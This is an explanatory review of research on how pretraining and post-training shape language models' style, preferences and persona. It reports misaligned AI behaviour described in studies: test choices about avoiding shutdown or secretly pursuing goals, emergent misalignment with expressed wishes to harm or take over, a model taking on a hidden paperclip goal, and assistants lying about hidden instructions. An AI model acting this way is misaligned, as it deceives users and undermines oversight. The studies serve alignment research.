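If post-training narrows a model's writing, further training might widen it again or move it towards a different style. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) tested whether further training could improve models' imitations of particular authors. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all current or former students of leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and three language models wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. The models first worked from a prompt, then repeated the task after fine-tuning on each author's complete works.

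The same 28 expert writers and 131 lay readers compared pairs of passages, one human and one generated, without knowing which was which. When the models were only prompted, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. After the models were fine-tuned, the experts preferred the generated passage in 62% of cases. Lay readers preferred the generated passages in both cases.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and specific choices of imagery and syntax. If the people who supply preference data judge like these lay readers, preference training will reward smooth prose even where experts find it clichéd.

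As with LIMA, fine-tuning probably drew mostly on abilities the models already had, since even ten novels contain only about a million tokens. The pretraining data may also have included many of these authors' books. If so, fine-tuning may mainly have made the models more likely to use a style they had already learned, perhaps by undoing some effects of post-training.

But fine-tuning on an author's complete works can also teach a model new habits of syntax and imagery, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Researchers could repeat it with authors whose first books came out after the models' pretraining ended. If fine-tuning helped as much with these authors, the models must have learned a good deal of the style from the new books. If a base model could imitate a familiar author well from a few sample passages, that would be evidence that it had the ability before fine-tuning.

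The experiment measured quality and fidelity to a style, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning makes a model's stories differ more from each other. The Norwegian model trained further on novels did score higher for variation and readability, but that score did not compare plots. Training models specifically to write stories is still uncommon. In the research Liu and colleagues surveyed, story generation relied almost entirely on prompts.

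### Teaching small storytellers by feedback

Much smaller models show more clearly how much pretraining a model needs before feedback can improve its stories. In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) pretrained a GPT-2 model on the BabyLM corpus and saved copies after 20 million to 900 million words, counting repeated passes. They then trained six of these copies to write stories. Each copy wrote about 331,000 short continuations of the same fairy-tale opening, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward combined these scores with a bonus for length.

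The copy with 20 million words of pretraining learned to write longer stories, but its scores stayed close to zero. The copy with 90 million words improved greatly and scored higher than the 500-million-word copy had before feedback. The researchers conclude that 1 million words of interactive training can improve storytelling as much as 410 million more words of pretraining. The 1 million words don't include the text the model wrote itself, which was many times longer. As with Talkie, the model that guided the training also gave the final scores, so the scores may overstate the improvement.

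The 900-million-word copy got better at tracking objects through a series of changes, a skill the reward did not directly target. Its accuracy, which did not depend on Llama's judgement, rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. The gain is small, but it suggests that practice at telling coherent stories may help a model keep track of what happens in them.

Feedback therefore worked only when it could build on what the model had learned in pretraining. It also did little to encourage variety, because the teacher scored each story separately, even for creativity. The model could have told the same well-rated story thousands of times without getting a lower score.

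## Where do a model's preferences and character come from?

Pretraining and post-training both shape a model's preferences, but researchers can separate their contributions in only a few cases. Assistants choose quite consistently when forced to pick between two outcomes, but they often avoid choosing when allowed to, and offering them an outcome they favour doesn't improve their work. The best evidence that pretraining matters is an experiment in which small models trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems became far more likely to choose the well-behaved option in a test. According to a broader explanation, the persona selection model, a language model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training picks out and refines one of them.

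### Forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ²:

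P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and a new kettle 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the parrot Φ(1) = 84% of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The choices are coherent if the same set of utilities also predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fitting.

This worked better with larger language models, which also produced fewer cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Deciding the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time.

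This rules out random answers, but it doesn't show what the ranking is based on. A model that always chose the longer description would never produce a cycle either. Pooling the two orders can also hide a bias towards one answer position, because a model that always answers "A" appears indifferent between the outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They inferred this ratio rather than asking the model for it. They fitted a utility curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives, and worked out which numbers had equal utility. The logarithm turns modest differences in utility into large ratios. If a is 1 for both countries and b differs by 2.3, the exchange rate is e^2.3, or about 10. If a is 2 for both, the same difference gives a rate of about 3.

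The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Their preferences therefore carried over from picking a lettered option to writing an answer, but the answers were still statements about imaginary situations.

### Changes in format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the answer scale, or had the models reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. A researcher who used only one format could easily mistake an effect of that format for a cultural attitude.

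When Khan and colleagues repeated part of *Utility Engineering* with an added option for indifference, its main findings about countries also did not replicate. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 other models could answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances, they gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences.

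These results don't show that the forced choices were random. Someone who considers all lives equally valuable may still lean one way when made to choose, and "it depends" is a sensible answer to many moral questions. Developers may also have trained assistants to avoid taking sides. A forced choice can detect a weak lean, but that isn't enough to call the lean a value. Adding a neutral option tests whether the model will express the lean when it doesn't have to.

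*Alignment Revisited* (2025) tests whether a model's choices stay the same when questions are reworded. It compares general questions with versions set in a particular context, and changes the description of the people saved in a choice between two medical programmes.

Inconsistent answers aren't necessarily noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several rankings together predict a model's choices better than a single ranking does. Suppose a third of a model's answers follow each of these rankings:

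- tea, coffee, milk
- coffee, milk, tea
- milk, tea, coffee

A model might use each of three rankings a third of the time: tea, coffee, milk; coffee, milk, tea; and milk, tea, coffee. Each ranking is consistent, but overall the model picks tea over coffee, coffee over milk, and milk over tea, each two thirds of the time. A model would behave like this if it answered as different characters at different times, or if it interpreted the question in several ways.

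### Preferences and the quality of work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They first made seven assistants choose between outcomes and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each assistant. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, reproducing the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues had found.

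The assistants then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a specific outcome if the assistant's entry won. Three language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. The table also shows the results when the researchers changed other parts of the prompt.

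| First entry | Second entry | First entry judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well | Not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other results show that the assistants could produce better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference, so the test could have detected a moderate effect.

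However, in three of the four subject areas, both outcomes saved lives, whether of people from different countries, people of different religions, or different animals. An assistant might rank these outcomes consistently and still have a good reason to work equally hard for all of them. Models did worse work for harmful outcomes, which suggests that larger differences between outcomes can matter. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may affect what an assistant chooses or recommends more than how well it writes.

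Comparing a model's answers to questionnaires with its decisions in games could help settle this. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) converts answers from fifteen economic choice tests to the scale it uses for decisions in games. It assumes that models usually favour options with higher utility but sometimes choose at random, so an occasional slip doesn't count as a preference. If the estimates from a model's test answers and game decisions agreed, that would be better evidence of a stable preference than either estimate alone.

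None of these designs can show where a preference came from.

### Political text and political leanings

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. But large assistants may also have had similar post-training, and the researchers did not vary either pretraining or post-training.

An older experiment did vary the text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on left-leaning or right-leaning news articles and Reddit posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire tended to move towards the leaning of the added text. This was early evidence that political text can change a model's expressed opinions without human feedback.

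But the researchers concentrated the partisan text at the end of training, whereas an ordinary corpus mixes opposing views throughout. A base model that agrees with a right-wing statement after training on right-wing news may also just be predicting what such a newspaper would print. The experiment doesn't show whether the leaning would remain after the model was trained to be a politically neutral assistant.

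### Pretraining on text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, followed a similar effect through both stages. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens:

- One had an ordinary corpus, which included people's discussions of AI.
- For another, a filter removed most text about AI, including stories about villains such as the computer HAL. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with other documents from the corpus.
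- The last two had the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents. In one case these described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other they described AI systems behaving well.

The test had 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from books, articles and interviews about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue its own goals, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the AI's own.

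For the base models, the prompt begins by stating that the model is an AI. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, averaged over four wordings and both orders of the options. Random guessing would score 50%.

For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated matching documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The documents were research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. The researchers used the other 1,503 questions, which had no matching documents, to test whether any effect went beyond the situations in the documents. The table gives the misalignment scores.

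| Training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, other questions | Post-trained model, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment from 45% to 9%. The reduction was nearly as large on questions that had no matching documents, so the model had evidently learned more than the right answers to particular questions.

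All four models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs. This narrowed the gap between the ordinary model and the one with the well-behaved examples from 36 points to 22, so pretraining still had a large effect. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, these two scored 34% and 9%, respectively.

Documents about badly behaved AI had a much smaller effect, and no effect on questions that had no matching documents. After post-training, the model trained on these documents did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training.

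The timing of the documents also mattered. In another version of the experiment, the researchers added them only during one billion extra tokens at the end of base-model training, half of them synthetic. When the documents showed badly behaved AI, misalignment rose to 74% in the base model and was still 46% after post-training. When they showed well-behaved AI, misalignment was 1% in the base model and 15% after post-training. Adding the documents late thus had nearly the same final benefit as adding them throughout, with about a tenth as much synthetic text.

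### What the added documents leave uncertain

The ordinary base model's score of 45% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it doesn't show that ordinary web text teaches a model to be hostile. The ordinary model also had the largest bias towards one answer position, which pulls its score towards 50% because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. Some of the improvement in the other models may therefore come from responding more to the content of the options.

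The synthetic documents closely resemble the test. They describe an AI that faces a similar dilemma, takes one of the two actions and has reasons for rejecting the other. Other language models wrote them, so they may also contain the style and attitudes of existing assistants. The documents had only a small effect on broader personality tests, and post-training removed most of the differences in traits such as psychopathy.

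In another experiment, the researchers added public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These stories reduced misalignment far less than the targeted documents did. The researchers suggest this may be because much of a story's text concerns plot, scenery and other characters, and because small models may not apply a lesson from an everyday scene to a high-stakes choice. But the stories were also less similar to the test questions than the targeted documents were, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of narrative.

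The model trained without AI text is the only direct evidence of what people's own writing contributes. Its advantage over the ordinary model shrank from 14 points before post-training to between 4 and 10 points afterwards, depending on the prompt. The researchers trained only one model on each mixture and reused the ordinary model's pretraining from an earlier project, so chance or small differences in training could account for some of the difference.

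A choice between two written actions is also an easy test. These models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools, where an AI might describe the right action and then take a different one. Even so, the fall from 45% to 9% is good evidence that a small share of pretraining text can strongly change what a model predicts an AI will do.

### A vintage model's moral judgements

Vintage models could show whether older text produces older attitudes. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) collected moral judgements from the chat version of Talkie, which was pretrained on text from before 1931. They turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences. One question was whether it is good or bad for a married woman to take a paid job when her husband can already support the household, and why.

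The researchers had 240 participants talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its judgements. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants who used Talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest from 5.49 to 4.66. Those who used GPT-5.5 lowered it only from 5.54 to 5.39.

Talkie's judgements apparently made the past seem less moral than the participants had imagined. But as Yakura and colleagues acknowledge, its attitudes may not match those of people in 1930. The researchers also selected clear, guessable answers for the task, though they favoured the positions Talkie took most often. Claude, a modern assistant, helped train Talkie as a chatbot, so some of Talkie's judgements may come from Claude.

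For a cleaner test, researchers could give the same unfinished sentences to the base version of Talkie and its twin trained on modern web text, then compare the probabilities each assigns to "good" and "bad". Any difference would have to come from pretraining, although it might reflect the usual wording of old books as well as their moral views.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a base model has to learn during pretraining how many kinds of people and characters talk and act, so that it can predict novels, speeches and forum threads. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant. In their account, when someone uses a chatbot, the underlying model is predicting what the Assistant would write next.

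The three Anthropic researchers do not claim that the basic idea is new. In 2022, Jacob Andreas described language models as models of agents, and the pseudonymous writer janus described them as simulators that can produce many characters. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots' behaviour as role-play.

In a strict version of the account, training on an example works like updating beliefs about a character. If x is a request, y the response and c a possible character, then

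P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

Suppose developers train a model on a response that contains a hidden security flaw nobody asked for. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Possible character | Probability before | Chance of adding the flaw | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional | 90% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 5% | 43% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 50% | 48% |

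A single real training example changes a model far less than this, but thousands could push it in the same direction. If the user had asked for a flawed program to use in a lesson, all three characters might well have written one, so the response would be weak evidence of which one was speaking.

### Evidence for selection

Experiments on how training generalises fit this pattern. Training models to write insecure code can make them express a desire to harm people or take over the world, a result known as emergent misalignment. When researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code, the broader misalignment did not appear. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to be Pangolin, although its training included no examples of Pangolin's answers.

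Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to train. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business claimed to be wearing a blazer and tie. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's response with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with the goal of making paperclips, a familiar example from writing about dangerous AI. These are anecdotes, but the behaviour more plausibly comes from human writing than from post-training.

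Evidence from inside the models is more direct. In GPT-4o, researchers found a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from immoral characters in pretraining text. Other researchers found a direction in post-trained models that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters, and the same direction exists in the corresponding base models. This account also fits Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that persona vectors extracted early in Olmo 3's pretraining could still steer the finished assistant.

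Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards reuse. They also cite *Alignment Pretraining* as evidence that training on descriptions of good or bad AI makes a post-trained assistant behave accordingly. For bad behaviour, this holds only for the models that received those descriptions late in training.

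### Predictions that could fail

Developers who want an assistant to keep its hidden instructions private could train it to claim that it doesn't know them, or to reply that it can't reveal them. Both answers protect the instructions, but the first is a lie. Based on the account, Marks and colleagues make a testable prediction that training on the lie will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

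Researchers could train two copies of a model, one on each reply, with the same number of examples, and then test their honesty on unrelated subjects. Equal honesty would count against the account, at least for small amounts of training.

If pretraining makes a good Assistant more probable at the start, it should take more evidence to turn that Assistant into a malicious one. But Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment. This result fits the idea poorly but doesn't refute it, because enough bad examples could overwhelm any starting expectation.

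Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, published four months after the account, is also hard to interpret. A character with strong preferences might work harder for an outcome it favours, but a conscientious professional would do equally good work for any harmless client. The account could therefore fit either result unless researchers described the character in advance.

Marks and colleagues' account is just as flexible about mistakes that no human would make. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and corrected itself in the next sentence. They suggest that the model is trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant and failing. That may be right, but very little evidence can count against the account if it treats human-like behaviour as support and inhuman behaviour as a failed portrayal.

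### Selection, distortion and new dispositions

Marks and colleagues set out several rival views. In the "operating system" view, which is closest to their own, the underlying model has no goals and simply runs the characters. At the other extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, in which the underlying model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves them.

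The "router" view falls between these. It holds that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could portray a lying Alice or switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob's denial would be honest, but the system would still deceive the user, and studying either character alone would not reveal the deception.

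One experiment shows that post-training can create a preference that appears outside the Assistant's lines. The researchers wrote a user message that offered one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. In one version, heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the task it preferred in other tests, while its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

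The difference must come from post-training, but it has several possible explanations. The Assistant's preferences may have leaked into other speakers' lines, or the model may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The model could also have acquired preferences that don't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment shows which explanation is right. It is, however, evidence against the idea that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor of pretraining text.

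Post-training may also distort a character so much that it is no longer useful to describe the process as selection. It can turn a slight preference into an overwhelming one, as the many lighthouse keepers called Elias in model-written stories suggest. An assistant that never tires of questions and almost never ends a conversation may have begun as a helpful human character, but few real people behave like that.

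### Longer reinforcement learning

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they expect that much longer post-training could weaken it. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone, so rewards can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from a character in a text. An assistant trained for long enough on tasks unlike anything people write about might acquire such behaviour in the same way.

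Studies differ on how much post-training can teach models. In one, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities.

The researchers report that, in their experience working with the models, their account didn't become noticeably less useful in 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they didn't measure this. *Alignment Pretraining* doesn't resolve the question either, because its post-training included no reinforcement learning. To test it, researchers could save checkpoints throughout a long run of reinforcement learning and record in advance how they expect the Assistant to behave in new situations, given its known traits. If these predictions became less accurate as training went on, while the model remained just as capable, that would mean its behaviour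 depended less and less on the character it started with.
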